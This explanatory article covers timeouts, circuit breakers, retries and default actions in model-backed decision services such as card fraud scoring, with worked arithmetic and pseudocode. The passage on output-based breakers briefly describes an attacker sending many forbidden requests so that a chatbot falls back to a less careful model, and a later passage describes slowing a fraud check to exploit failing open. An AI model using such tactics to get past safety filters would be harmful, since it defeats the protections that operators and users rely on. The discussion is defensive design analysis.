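# Timeouts, circuit breakers and default actions in decision services that depend on a model

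## What does a decision service do when its model gives no answer?

A model-backed decision service is software that sends the details of a case to a trained model, gets back a score or verdict, and turns it into an action such as allow, refuse or stop. Banks use these services to screen card payments, and web security companies use them to screen requests to websites. A chatbot operator may run a safety filter (vendors also call it a guardrail), which is a classifier that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and can block them. A robotaxi's software decides many times a second whether the car should proceed.

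A decision service's default action is what it does with a case when the model's answer is late, missing or in a form the service cannot use. Doing nothing counts as a default action because it still affects the outcome. For example, a shop may be left waiting for its money, or a car that gets no new instruction may keep moving. The default action decides the case whether somebody chose it with care or it follows from how a programmer happened to write the error handling.

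### One card payment

When a customer buys a €60 pair of shoes online by card, the shop's acquirer, the financial institution that submits its card transactions, sends an authorization request to the issuer, the institution that issued the card. Increase, a company that sells banking services to software developers, uses the terms "acquirer" and "issuer" in its documentation. The issuer's reply determines whether the payment goes through.

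The issuer runs a fraud check before it replies. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a European retail bank, which it calls representative. The software first looks up the amount, the type of merchant, whether the device matches one the customer has used before, how far the purchase is from the customer's home region, and how often and how much the card has paid in the last hour, day and week. It uses this data to compute 87 numbers, called features. The model, a set of 250 small decision trees, turns the features into a probability of fraud, which the software compares with a threshold. If the probability is below the threshold, the payment clears. If it is above, the software either blocks the payment or sends it to a queue for a human analyst, depending on the size of the payment and the model's margin of confidence. The whole sequence,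 including producing an explanation of the score, must finish within 200 milliseconds. This limit is not unusual, as Mastercard says its own fraud product takes 125 milliseconds to generate a score.

The bank handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which roughly 0.08%, or about 3,400, are fraudulent. In testing, the model caught 83% of frauds, and 71% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. At those rates, it misses about 570 frauds and flags about 1,100 legitimate payments on a normal day. Any default action has to be judged against those error rates, not against perfect detection.

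### Five ways to get no answer

*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025), by Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues at Trustly, lists four failures. Trustly moves payments directly between bank accounts and scores them with open banking data, which is account data that the customer's own bank supplies to outside firms. The company connects to more than 99% of financial institutions in the United States, any of which can go down.

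The data can be missing. In the shoe example, the lookup of last week's spending would return nothing. The data can also be corrupted, as when a counter of recent payments is stuck at zero. The model can be unreachable because its server is down, or it can respond late, often to only a small number of requests. Trustly's request volume jumps on weekends with American football games, and such surges make response times more erratic.

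The fifth failure is an answer that arrives in time but is unusable, such as a fraud probability of 1.7 or a line of text where the software expects a number. Airwallex and Stripe, which let customers issue cards and connect their own decision software, both treat this failure separately from lateness. The sample error record in Airwallex's *Handle exceptions* shows a reply that arrived after 300 milliseconds, far inside the limit, but that the platform could not accept as valid. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* lists one code for a reply that Stripe cannot process or that names an invalid version of its interface, and another code for every other failure. Both pages apply to any software the customer connects, whether or not it uses a model.

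Some of these failures are harder to notice than others. A dead server, a late reply and a malformed reply all produce an event that software can catch. Missing data may not, because many tree-based models accept gaps in their input, and a careless lookup fills a gap with a zero. Corrupted data is the hardest to notice. The model returns an ordinary-looking score of 0.03 well within its time budget, and the payment clears without a default action because the service has detected no failure. Only a check on the inputs would catch the corruption. As Polleti and colleagues point out, developers can train a model to cope better with bad inputs, but training does not help when the model's server is down or slow.

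An outage can also cause a data failure after the model comes back. In *Fault Tolerance*, a page for its clients, the fraud-scoring vendor Fraudio asks them to send in the payments it missed during an outage, so that its models have complete data. If nobody adds the missing payments after an outage at noon, the bank's count of payments in the last hour will still be too low at half past twelve, even though the model is running again.

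### How long to wait

The timeout is the longest the service waits for an answer before it goes on without one. Several timeouts can apply to the €60 payment at once, one inside another. The fraud check has 200 milliseconds. The issuer's whole reply has a limit of 2 seconds if the issuer works through Stripe, or 2.5 seconds if it works through Airwallex, which attributes its figure to the card network's requirements. Increase puts a deadline on each request as a timestamp, and fetching the request, deciding and replying must all finish by then.

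Each timeout has its own default action. If the issuer's software stops waiting for the model after 200 milliseconds and applies its own default, Airwallex receives an ordinary reply. If the software is still waiting after 2.5 seconds, Airwallex applies its own default, even if the issuer's would have been different. Stripe offers a further fallback, still in preview, for when the card network cannot reach Stripe.

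The layers can easily conflict. Fraudio suggests a 2-second timeout for payment scores and, where the client's process has room for it, one immediate retry, which makes 4 seconds in the worst case. If an issuer used those settings behind Stripe's 2-second limit and programmed its fraud check to let payments through on failure, that instruction would never take effect when the scoring service hung, because Stripe would already have decided the payment under its own setting.

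### What happens to the shoes

A service that *fails open* lets a case through when it cannot make the check, so the €60 payment clears without a score. Fraudio recommends this, telling clients to "allow transaction authorizations to proceed by default" after errors and timeouts. A service that *fails closed* refuses or blocks the case instead, so the customer sees a declined card. The sample records on Airwallex's page show a decline as the default action, although the issuer sets the default. Stripe's timeout setting allows either. These sources don't show that one default is better than the other, because Fraudio gives no argument for its advice and Airwallex's decline is a sample value.

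If the European bank's model is unavailable for ten minutes, about 29,000 payments arrive without a score, assuming an even flow through the day, and about 23 of them are fraudulent. A service that fails open clears all 23, while one that fails closed stops them but also refuses about 29,000 honest payments. Which outcome is worse depends on how much each fraud and each refusal costs.

Those 29,000 payments are 0.7% of the day's total. The share of cases settled by the default action instead of the main model is the *undecided fraction*. Airwallex's notifications include a field that records whether the default action applied, which helps an issuer count these cases. The field covers only Airwallex's own default, so a payment that the issuer's software approved by default after its own 200-millisecond timeout looks like any other approval unless the issuer records the default separately.

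Refusing a request and letting it through are the crudest options. A service can also *fail stale*, which means continuing with the last version of the model, data or configuration known to work. For example, if the service cannot load this morning's spending profile for the card, it scores the shoe purchase with last night's. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, uses the term in a 2026 post. It now prefers the last known good configuration wherever there is one, and has chosen between failing open and failing closed for each remaining case. Old data does not help when the server is down, because the service still needs something that can compute a score.

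A *hold* postpones the case until the model recovers or a person decides. The bank has little time to hold a card authorization, because it must reply to the network within seconds. The shop can wait longer, taking the order but keeping the shoes in the warehouse until a late score arrives or an employee has looked at the order. The analysts' queue that Mestre and colleagues describe resembles a hold, but it contains payments that the model has scored and flagged as suspicious.

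Finally, a *fallback model* is a simpler model, a model that uses different data, or a fixed rule that decides when the main model cannot. Trustly trains versions of its fraud model that each leave out one group of features. When the customer's bank sends no data, the service switches to a version trained without that data. A fixed rule for the shoes might approve anything under €100 from a device the customer has used before. Stripe sells a rule-based fallback called Autopilot, which approves or declines payments when the issuer's system is down or sends an invalid reply. Stripe warns issuers that approved payments don't show that their own system is healthy, since Autopilot may have approved them during an error.

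### An open breaker and failing open

Many services put a circuit breaker between themselves and the model, a component that stops calls to a dependency after too many failures and later tries a few calls to see whether it has recovered. The terms come from electricity, where an open switch carries no current. According to arc42, a project that publishes reference material for software architects, an open breaker makes requests fail at once without calling the remote service, and a closed breaker is the normal, healthy condition. The term "fail open" comes instead from doors and gates, which let people through when open.

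When the breaker in front of the fraud model opens, no request reaches the model, and whether the €60 payment clears depends on how the service fails. If it fails open, every payment clears unchecked, and if it fails closed, every payment is rejected. An engineer who reads "breaker open" in a log and concludes that customers can still pay has a fair chance of being wrong. It is safer to state both that the breaker is open and whether the service fails open or closed.

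"Circuit breaker" also refers to the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall sharply, and to a 2024 method of training language models not to produce harmful output. Neither concerns calls between programs.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

The word "fail-safe" is harder to handle, because it has two meanings and they can call for opposite actions.

In engineering, a fail-safe design moves to a state that does no harm, or as little as possible, when part of it breaks. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, applies this principle to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The beam may circulate only while the protection systems give a permit. If a sensor, cable or controller inside the protection system fails, the system withdraws the permit and the machine extracts the beam. Sakharov requires that a broken protection must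 not "silently preserve permission" for the operation it protects. The dangerous case is a latent failure, in which the protection has failed but the permit is still on. The payment with the stuck counter is such a case, because the fraud check has stopped working but the service still relies on it to clear payments.

Sakharov also puts a limit on time. For a fail-safe response that has to act while the hazard develops,

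time to notice the failure + time to decide + time to act < time available.

For the shoe purchase, the issuer must answer before Stripe or Airwallex times out. A later refusal has no effect because that service's default action has already decided the authorization.

In the narrower sense used in computer security, a "fail-safe" system refuses access unless it finds grounds to grant it. This default makes mistakes easier to notice. When a system requires explicit permission, a programming error usually causes a wrongful refusal and somebody complains, whereas an error in a system that lists what to keep out lets something in, which can go unnoticed for a long time. This holds to some extent for payments, where a customer whose card is declined calls the bank the same day but may discover a fraudulent payment only when reading the statement. *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry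 in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, likewise classes as a flaw any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available.

The security and engineering meanings of "fail-safe" conflict at an emergency exit with an electric lock. When the power fails, the security rule keeps the door locked, while the engineering rule unlocks it so that people can escape a fire. The conflict is usually milder with payments, though not for someone whose card stops working at a pharmacy counter. Sakharov points out that fail-safe behaviour belongs to a particular protection against a particular hazard, so no component is fail-safe absolutely. Refusing the €60 payment protects against fraud, but it is itself the failure if the hazard is leaving an honest customer unable to pay. An instruction to "make the fraud check fail-safe" is therefore incomplete unless it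 specifies the hazard.

A fault-tolerant system keeps doing its job when a part breaks, whereas a fail-safe system may stop doing its job to avoid harm. Running a second copy of the fraud model in another data centre is an example of fault tolerance, because if the first copy fails, the second can score the payment without the customer noticing. Sakharov treats the two approaches as complementary, with spare parts to keep the protection running and a fail-safe response for when they no longer can.

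Trustly's design strongly favours fault tolerance. It backs up the main model with the versions trained without certain data, then with retries, and finally with a small model inside the payment application. Polleti and colleagues put the small model there so that a risk check would still run if only the application server were up. If that server also goes down, the application cannot process payments, so no risk check is needed. The service still needs a default action because a bug in the small model could leave a payment without a score.

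## How do timeouts and circuit breakers work when the dependency is a model?

Trustly's service uses its retries and spare models only after a call to the main model fails or times out. If the server is down, the connection can fail immediately. If the server is slow, the service waits until the timeout expires, so the length of the timeout affects how many cases the main model handles, even on days without an outage.

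### Setting the timeout

Engineers base the timeout on percentiles of response time rather than the average, because most replies arrive quickly and a few take many times longer. In a list of 1,000 response times sorted from fastest to slowest, the 50th percentile (p50, or the median) is about the 500th, and the 99th percentile (p99) is about the 990th. A timeout set at p99 cuts off the slowest ten calls, or 1% of the calls to a healthy model.

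*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, describes Amazon's usual way of setting a timeout. A team chooses a rate of false timeouts it can accept, such as 0.1%, and sets the timeout at the matching percentile of the dependency's latency, here p99.9.

In a decision service, each false timeout sends a case to the default action when the model was about to answer. The European bank from the shoe example handles 4.2 million payments a day. If its 200-millisecond limit were at the model's p99 latency, 42,000 payments a day would get the default action even with everything working normally. That is more than the 29,000 that arrive during a ten-minute outage. At p99.9, it would be 4,200.

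The chance of a timeout grows when a case needs several calls. Suppose an insurer's claims software makes ten model calls in a row, each with a timeout at p99, and the delays are independent. All ten calls finish in time with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so 9.6% of claims lose at least one call. *Tail Scale* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a case that waits for N calls, each with a chance w of being slow, is slow with probability 1 − (1 − w)ᴺ. The formula also covers calls that run in parallel, provided the service needs every reply. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) applies it to requests that wait for 100 servers, each slow one time in a hundred, and 63% of those requests are slow. Cutting the insurer's loss to about 1% would require a timeout at p99.9 for each of the ten calls. Real delays are often not independent, since one long document may slow all ten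 calls. Fewer claims then time out, but the ones that do tend to be of the same kind.

The percentile method works badly when nearly all calls take the same time. If p50 is 95 milliseconds and p99.9 is 100, a 100-millisecond timeout fails about half the calls once the model slows down by 5 milliseconds. The Amazon Builders' Library suggests adding some padding in such cases. It also describes a 20-millisecond timeout that caused trouble only after new software releases. The timer included setting up a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds, and a freshly started server had no connections yet. The engineers first raised the timeout and later had each server open its connections before it received traffic.

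A very long timeout is dangerous too. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service with 1,000 worker threads, each of which handles one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second and needs 100 milliseconds for each, so about 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests start to hang forever and the deadline is 100 seconds, the 50 new hanging requests each second would need 5,000 threads. The service would run out of threads and handle only about 20% of its traffic. With a deadline of one second, the hanging requests would hold 50 threads and the rest would go through as usual. This matters even to a service that fails open, because a request that never gets a thread never reaches the code that would let it through.

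### Passing the deadline on

When a case goes through several programs, each one needs the amount of total time left. Google recommends that every program send the remaining time with its call. If program A allows 30 seconds and uses 7 before it calls B, then B gets 23. If B uses 4 before it calls C, C gets 19. The timestamp that Increase attaches to each card authorization serves the same purpose.

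Setting a fixed time limit at every step can waste a lot of work. In Google's example, A gives B 10 seconds, and B uses 8 of them before calling C with a fixed limit of 20. The call waits in C's queue for 5 seconds, so C starts work with 15 seconds left on its own limit, although A's limit expired 3 seconds earlier. If C is a language model, it may keep generating an answer that nobody will read while other requests wait. Google therefore also advises passing cancellations down the chain of calls, so that the model's server can drop the job when the caller is no longer waiting.

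### How retries multiply

Many failures are brief and random, so a second try often succeeds. If 1% of calls fail independently, one retry cuts the failures to 0.01% and adds only 1% to the load. But the Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish", because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances. When the server is failing because it is overloaded, the extra calls make the failure worse.

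The load multiplies if several layers retry. Suppose the payment application calls the fraud service, which calls a gateway, which calls the model, and each caller tries up to three times. A single payment can then send 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to a struggling model. The Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of five such layers, which can produce 243 calls, and Google gives the example of three layers that make four attempts each, which can produce 64. This goes unnoticed in normal operation because first tries succeed and the retry code hardly runs.

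Both companies advise engineers to retry in only one layer. They also recommend exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failed try, and jitter, a random addition to the wait that keeps clients from all retrying at once. Google also recommends a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for each process. Once a process has used up its budget, it lets requests fail instead of retrying them.

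Long waits between tries rarely fit a card payment, where the whole fraud check must finish within 200 milliseconds. Retries can also corrupt a model's input. If the fraud service adds one to the card's count of recent payments each time it receives a request, three tries make one purchase look like three. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends making calls with side effects idempotent, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. The fraud service could do this by giving each payment an identifier and counting it only once.

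### When the outage outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service down after the original problem has gone away. Bronson and colleagues (2021) proposed a common framework for such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. Engineers already knew them by names like "retry storm" and "death spiral". Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers know the problem well.

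In the framework, a *vulnerable* system handles its normal load but has too little spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a bad software release, overloads it. The system is in a *metastable failure* when a sustaining effect, often retries, creates enough extra work to keep it overloaded after the trigger has ended.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then falls back to 5. The server recovers if its queue holds up to 35 requests, but with a limit of 150 it does not recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation, although new demand is only half its capacity.

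A server that handles 10 requests a second takes 15 seconds to work through a full queue of 150, so every client has timed out before the server reaches its request. The server is fully busy but produces nothing of use. Clients send each request up to six times, including retries, so 5 new requests a second can become 30, which keeps the queue full. With a queue of 35, the wait is 3.5 seconds, so replies arrive within the time limit, clients stop retrying, and the backlog clears.

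Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, attribute the fault to how the client and server interact, since each behaves sensibly on its own. In their simulation, the server can handle 35 requests per time step, the normal load is 30, and the client retries every four steps indefinitely. The system recovers from a mild surge, but after a severe one the backlog grows without limit, partly because the server spends its time on retries of requests it has already served. Exponential backoff removes the failure, but they prefer to have the server keep retries in a separate queue and serve first tries before them, which avoids the long waits of backoff.

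It is harder to establish how often this happens. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, one from inside Twitter and the rest from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted over three days. Operators usually had to reduce the load to recover, for example by dropping requests. The sample is skewed towards severe outages because those get public reports, and the researchers often had to judge from the reports whether a failure qualified. Still, the sample shows that a short trigger can lead to hours of default actions, and four hours at the European bank would affect 700,000 payments.

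These failures also happen at model providers, and Isaacs and colleagues list an outage at OpenAI among recent examples. A customer cannot repair the provider's queues, but it can avoid adding 27 calls to them for every case.

### The circuit breaker step by step

According to Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014), Nygard popularised the circuit breaker for software in *Release It!* (2007). Netflix released Hystrix, a widely used implementation, in 2012. A Netflix team had begun the work that led to it in 2011, according to InfoQ's *Netflix Hystrix* (2012).

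While *closed*, the breaker records the result of every call, and when too many have failed it becomes *open*. After a set time it moves to a third state, *half-open*, in which a few trial calls decide whether it closes or opens again. The following version trips when 10 of the last 20 calls have failed, stays open for 30 seconds, and needs three successful trial calls to close:

```
decide(case):
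    if state == OPEN:
        if now - opened_at < 30 s:
            return default_action(case)
        state = HALF_OPEN
        started = 0; succeeded = 0

    if state == HALF_OPEN:
        if started == 3:
            return default_action(case)
        started += 1

    reply = call_model(case, timeout = 200 ms)
    ok = arrived_in_time(reply) and usable(reply)

    if state == HALF_OPEN:
        if not ok:
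            state = OPEN; opened_at = now
        else:
            succeeded += 1
            if succeeded == 3:
                state = CLOSED; clear(window)
    else if state == CLOSED:
        add ok to window            # keeps the last 20 results
        if window is full and failures(window) >= 10:
            state = OPEN; opened_at = now

    if ok: return action_for(reply)
    return default_action(case)
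```

Suppose the service receives ten cases a second, and the model's server hangs at noon after a long run of successes.

| Time | Event | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | The server hangs | closed |
| 12:00:01.1 | The tenth call in a row times out, which makes 10 failures in the last 20 calls | opens |
| 12:00:31.1 | The first of three trial calls goes out | half-open |
| 12:00:31.3 | That trial call times out | opens again |
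| 12:00:40.0 | The server recovers, but no calls reach it | open |
| 12:01:01.3 | The next three trial calls begin | half-open |
| 12:01:01.6 | The third trial call succeeds | closed |

About a dozen cases wait the full 200 milliseconds before the breaker opens. After that, almost every case gets its default action immediately, and no thread sits idle. The breaker stays open for more than 21 seconds after the model recovers, so about 210 cases get the default action even though the model is healthy. A shorter open period would reduce that number but would send trial calls more often to a server that may need less traffic to recover.

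### Noise in a small window

Twenty results are a small sample. If each call fails independently with a probability of 30%, the chance that 10 or more of 20 fail is about 4.8%. An operator who sets the threshold at 50% presumably doesn't want the breaker to open at a failure rate of 30%, and in any one window it usually won't.

But a busy service goes through many windows. Each has a 4.8% chance of tripping the breaker, so a trip comes after an average of 21 separate windows, or about 420 calls. The European bank receives nearly 49 payments a second, so a single breaker handling all of them would trip in about nine seconds on average. The code above uses a rolling window, so successive windows overlap and the breaker trips even sooner.

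With a window of 200 calls and the same 50% threshold, a 30% failure rate would almost never trip the breaker. In a total outage, however, the breaker would open after 100 failures instead of 10. This would take two seconds at the bank, a minor delay, but over a minute and a half at one call a second. The Hystrix defaults, as given in Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*, measure the window in time instead of calls. The breaker opens when more than half the calls in the last 10 seconds have failed, provided there were more than 20 calls. At the bank's volume, that window would contain nearly 490 calls. At two or three calls a second, the sample would again be only 20 or 30.

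### What changes with a model

The mechanisms described so far would also work for a database. A model differs in how long it takes to respond, how it rejects requests, and what a bad response looks like.

Response time may depend on the input. The bank's 250 small decision trees take about the same time for a pair of shoes as for a sofa, but a language model takes longer to read a long document and longer still to write a long answer. Google warns that short deadlines can make requests that need a lot of computation fail consistently, and the overall failure rate may hide this. If 2% of documents are too long to process in time, the service has a 98% success rate even though every one of those long documents fails. Separate timeouts for short and long inputs help.

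Retrying a model call that is slow because its input is long is mostly futile. Dean and Barroso describe hedged requests, in which the client sends a second copy to another server if the first is slow and uses whichever answer comes back first. In a Google benchmark, this cut the 99.9th-percentile time for reading 1,000 stored values from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with 2% more requests. They explain that it worked because the delay usually came from interference on one server and had little to do with the request itself. Hedging can therefore help when a model call is slow because the server is busy, but a 200-page contract will take just as long on the second server, so it needs a longer limit or different treatment.

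Companies that sell access to models commonly cap how many calls a customer may make per minute and refuse calls over the cap, typically with HTTP status code 429, "too many requests". The model is still working, so the caller should slow down. Sample code from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, retries after a 429 or a gateway timeout and stops on other errors. Google wants servers to return a specific status for overload so that clients back off.

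A circuit breaker that counts rate-limit refusals as ordinary failures can block calls the provider would have answered. Suppose the provider allows 100 calls a minute and the service sends 250. The provider refuses 150 of them, a failure rate of 60%, and the breaker opens. The service now gets no answers, although it could have had 100 a minute. When the trial calls succeed, the breaker closes, the full 250 a minute resume, and the cycle repeats. It would be better to leave these refusals out of the breaker's count, limit the service to 100 calls a minute, and choose which cases get them.

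The breaker counts a bad answer that arrives on time as a failure only if the answer fails the `usable` test in the code, which a developer has to write. For a fraud score, the test might require a number between 0 and 1, which would reject both the line of text and the score of 1.7. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) reports that several breaker libraries, including Hystrix, let developers specify which errors or return values count as failures. But if the model returns 0.03 for every payment, each reply passes the test, and the fault is visible only across many replies.

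### Breakers that trip on output

An output-based breaker compares a model's recent answers, taken as a group, with its normal answers. Companies have published little about using such breakers with models, but Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* describes a design that would also work for them. Slack's internal system for testing new code looks up a dependency's error rate in a monitoring database, reuses the figure for up to 60 seconds, and postpones test jobs while the rate is at or above a threshold. To monitor a model, an engineer could replace the error rate with a statistic calculated from the model's answers.

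Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot's model refuse 40% of requests instead of the usual 2%. An ordinary breaker stays closed because every refusal is well-formed text that arrives on time. A breaker that trips when refusals exceed 10% of the last 500 replies would open soon after the update. In normal operation, about 10 of every 500 replies would be refusals, and the breaker would need more than 50 to trip, so chance alone would hardly ever open it.

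A breaker takes longer to detect that a rare verdict has stopped. At the error rates given for the European bank, the model flags about 3,900 payments a day, fewer than one in a thousand. If it got stuck at a score of 0.03, it would flag none. A healthy model would raise fewer than three flags a minute on average, and about 7% of minutes would have none by chance. Over five minutes it would raise nearly 14 on average, and the chance of none is about one in 800,000. A breaker could therefore safely trip after five minutes without a flag, by which time some 14,600 payments would have cleared, about 12 of them fraudulent. These figures assume an even flow of payments, so the breaker would have to wait longer at night, when there are fewer.

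A breaker that monitors a statistic of the model's output, such as the share of payments flagged, misses any fault that doesn't change that statistic. If a broken lookup makes the model flag the wrong payments but the usual number of them, the share stays the same. A fault confined to one type of shop doesn't show up in the overall share. A breaker that compares the share with last week's misses slow drift, because last week's share has drifted too.

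The breaker can also trip when the model is right. During a real wave of fraud, the share of flags jumps, and a breaker that is set to treat such a jump as a malfunction disconnects the model when the bank needs it most. An attacker could trip a breaker deliberately. If a chatbot's operator falls back to a less careful model when refusals surge, anyone who can send enough forbidden requests can trigger the switch. A one-sided breaker, which trips only when flags or refusals vanish, would avoid this danger, but it would also miss the faulty update that refuses 40% of requests.

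The circuit breaker also needs different trial calls to test whether a model has recovered. Three unflagged ordinary payments don't show that a stuck model is working again, because a working model leaves nearly all payments unflagged too. Test cases with known answers, including some obvious frauds, would immediately show whether it is working.

Slack's experience suggests being cautious about letting a breaker act on its own from the start. Its engineers first had the software send a notice when a breaker would have opened, and only later let it postpone jobs. They also chose to keep the breaker closed when the monitoring database is unavailable, so that jobs continue. That is reasonable for test jobs, but with a fraud model it would be the kind of latent failure Sakharov warns about, because the output check would have stopped while payments kept clearing as if it were running. An alarm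 on the monitoring would at least reveal the failure.

### Partial failures and broad breakers

Some engineers doubt that circuit breakers are a good idea. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker imagines a database that stores people's records on three machines by first letter: A to H, I to R, and S to Z. A surge of requests for people named Aaron overloads the A-to-H machine. If the breaker in front of the database opens, it also blocks requests for Jane and Tracy, whose records are on the other two machines. If it stays closed, it has no effect. Brooker argues that modern systems are built to keep serving other users when one part fails, while breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures".

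If the bank's model fails on a random 30% of payments and one breaker covers all the traffic, the 20-call breaker trips after about nine seconds. It then stays open for 30 seconds and closes only if all three trial calls succeed, which happens 0.7³ = 34% of the time. On average it takes nearly three open periods, or about 87 seconds, to close, so it is open about 91% of the time. The breaker therefore cuts the share of payments that the model decides from 70% to about 6%. A larger window would fix this example, but it does not answer Brooker's objection. A model that fails on 60% of payments would trip even a well-tuned breaker, which would then block calls for the 40% of payments that the model could still have judged.

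Meiklejohn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from cases at DoorDash, a food delivery company with more than 500 internal services. In their simplified example, an ordering service calls a payment service to create, change and cancel payments, and one breaker covers all three functions. When a bug makes cancellations fail, the breaker opens and customers can't place orders either, even though the function for creating payments still works. In a real incident of this type at DoorDash, a bug in one kind of order stopped cancellations for every kind.

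In another incident, an outside program crawling DoorDash's website sent malformed requests. A service deep inside the system correctly rejected them, but the service that called it converted each rejection into a general server error. A circuit breaker further up counted those errors until it opened and cut off real customers. Similarly, if a model's breaker counts every rejected input as a model failure, one user who keeps uploading corrupt files could disconnect the model for everyone.

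These cases come from a single company, and the paper does not measure how often breakers do more harm than good. But they show that a breaker can cause harm without any unusual fault. It is enough for several functions to share one piece of calling code, which programmers normally aim for.

### Narrower breakers, or breakers on retries only

One remedy is to give each part that can fail separately its own breaker. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose breakers that keep separate counts by the path a request has taken through the services, or by selected details of the request, such as whether an order is for takeout or delivery. They consider the path version to have lower overhead and recommend that developers structure their programs to suit it. A service that depends on a model could keep separate breakers for different model versions, for different hosting regions, and for short and long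 inputs.

Brooker doubts that a caller can know enough to draw these lines, since it would have to predict whether a particular call is likely to work, and it mostly shouldn't need to know how the system it calls is laid out internally. This objection is strong when someone else hosts the model, because the customer can see input length and region but not which machines share a fault. Narrow breakers also bring back the noise. At the bank, a window of 200 calls fills in four seconds, but if the bank splits its traffic evenly over 50 breakers, each breaker's window takes more than three minutes to fill.

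The other remedy restricts only retries. Every case still gets one try at the model, so the restriction can't turn a partial failure into a total one. Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* compares two ways to do this in a simulation with 100 clients. One is a breaker that stops retries when the failure rate passes a threshold. The other is a token bucket, a counter that loses one token for each retry and gains a fraction of a token, say a tenth, for each success. If 5 calls in 100 fail, the 95 successes add 9.5 tokens, enough to retry all 5. If 50 fail, the 50 successes add 5 tokens, so about one failure in ten gets a retry.

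In Brooker's comparison, the circuit breaker and the token buckets both limited the extra load from retries when failures were common, and still rescued many calls when failures were rare. The breaker tripped early, at around half the expected failure rate, because each client judged the failure rate from its own few calls. When Brooker split the same traffic among 1,000 clients, the breaker allowed almost no retries, while the token buckets, which started full, emptied so slowly that clients almost always retried. The Amazon Builders' Library prefers token buckets, arguing that breakers switch a system between two modes, which makes it harder to test and can lengthen recovery.

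Restricting retries doesn't shorten the wait on the first try, so the usefulness of a full breaker depends on how long that wait can be. The bank's fraud check waits at most 200 milliseconds, so even if the model hangs, only about ten payments are waiting at any moment. If the check makes no retries, the model never receives more than its usual load. The bank would gain very little from a full breaker, unless the model's servers cannot restart under normal traffic, and the breaker could raise the failure rate from 30% to 94%. If the model hung for a chatbot with the same number of requests and a 30-second timeout, nearly 1,500 conversations would be stuck at once, each holding a connection and a waiting user. A full breaker would be useful for that chatbot. It should measure failures over a window large enough that chance alone is unlikely to trip it, and cover no more than the part of the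 model service that fails together.

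## What does a timeout do to the safety of a decision that was never made?

When a bank's fraud check stops waiting for the model after 200 milliseconds, the shop still needs a reply about the customer's €60 payment, and the default action determines that reply. Customers are therefore affected by both the model, which the bank has tested, and the default action, which it may never have examined.

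A test result such as "catches 83% of frauds" applies only to payments that the model scored, not to those that went through without a score.

### Adding the default to the sum

The harm rate of the whole service is a weighted average:

total harm rate = (1 − q) × harm rate on answered cases + q × harm rate of the default on unanswered cases

q is the fraction of cases left undecided, whether because of a timeout, an open breaker or a malformed reply. The formula holds for any model and any default, because every case is either decided or undecided. "Harm" has to mean the same thing in both terms, so a bank that cares about both missed frauds and refused customers needs to do a separate calculation for each.

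In this example, a service receives a million payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its model catches 90% of the fraudulent payments it checks. The service fails open, so a payment clears if its check times out. The table compares a service with no timeouts to two in which 1% of payments, or 10,000, time out.

| | No timeouts | 1% time out at random | 1% time out, and 2% of those are fraudulent |
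|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds the model sees | 2,000 | 1,980 | 1,800 |
| Frauds the model misses | 200 | 198 | 180 |
| Frauds the default lets through | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Total frauds that pass | 200 | 218 | 380 |
| Share of all fraud caught | 90% | 89.1% | 81% |

The model misses 180 frauds in the last column, down from 200 in the first. Anyone who monitors only the model would see a slight improvement, although the total number of frauds that pass has nearly doubled.

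The damage depends on how many fraudulent payments time out, and only indirectly on how many payments time out overall. The model would have caught nine in ten of the frauds that timed out, so 20 such frauds add 18 to the number that pass, and 200 add 180. If the bank knows only that 1% of payments time out, it can't estimate its losses well. Those 10,000 payments might contain no fraud, in which case 200 frauds pass, or all of it, in which case 2,000 pass.

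Timeouts can even change which of two models is better. Suppose the bank considers a slower model that catches 95% of the frauds it scores but causes 1% of payments to time out, while its present model catches 90% and never times out. If the timeouts are random, the slower model lets through 119 frauds, compared with 200 at present. If 2% of the timed-out payments are fraudulent, it lets through 290. In both cases, the slower model would look better if the bank compared the two on stored payments with no time limit.

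The 2% is an assumption, but it could come about in practice. A server that pauses at random delays legitimate and fraudulent payments alike. But a gang that tests thousands of stolen card numbers in a few minutes may overload the fraud check, so that timeouts happen when fraud is most common. An attacker who knows that the service fails open could also slow the check on purpose. If a language model screens documents, submitting a very long one might be enough to slow it.

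Failing closed moves the harm to honest customers, because the service would refuse all 10,000 timed-out payments. It would stop 20 frauds and refuse 9,980 honest payments if the timeouts are random, or stop 200 frauds and refuse 9,800 honest payments if 2% of the timed-out payments are fraudulent. The number of honest payments refused is nearly the same in both cases.

### Accuracy that rises when cases drop out

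Payments that time out may also be ones the model would have judged badly. If so, waiting longer would have helped less than the table suggests, but the accuracy on answered cases would be more misleading.

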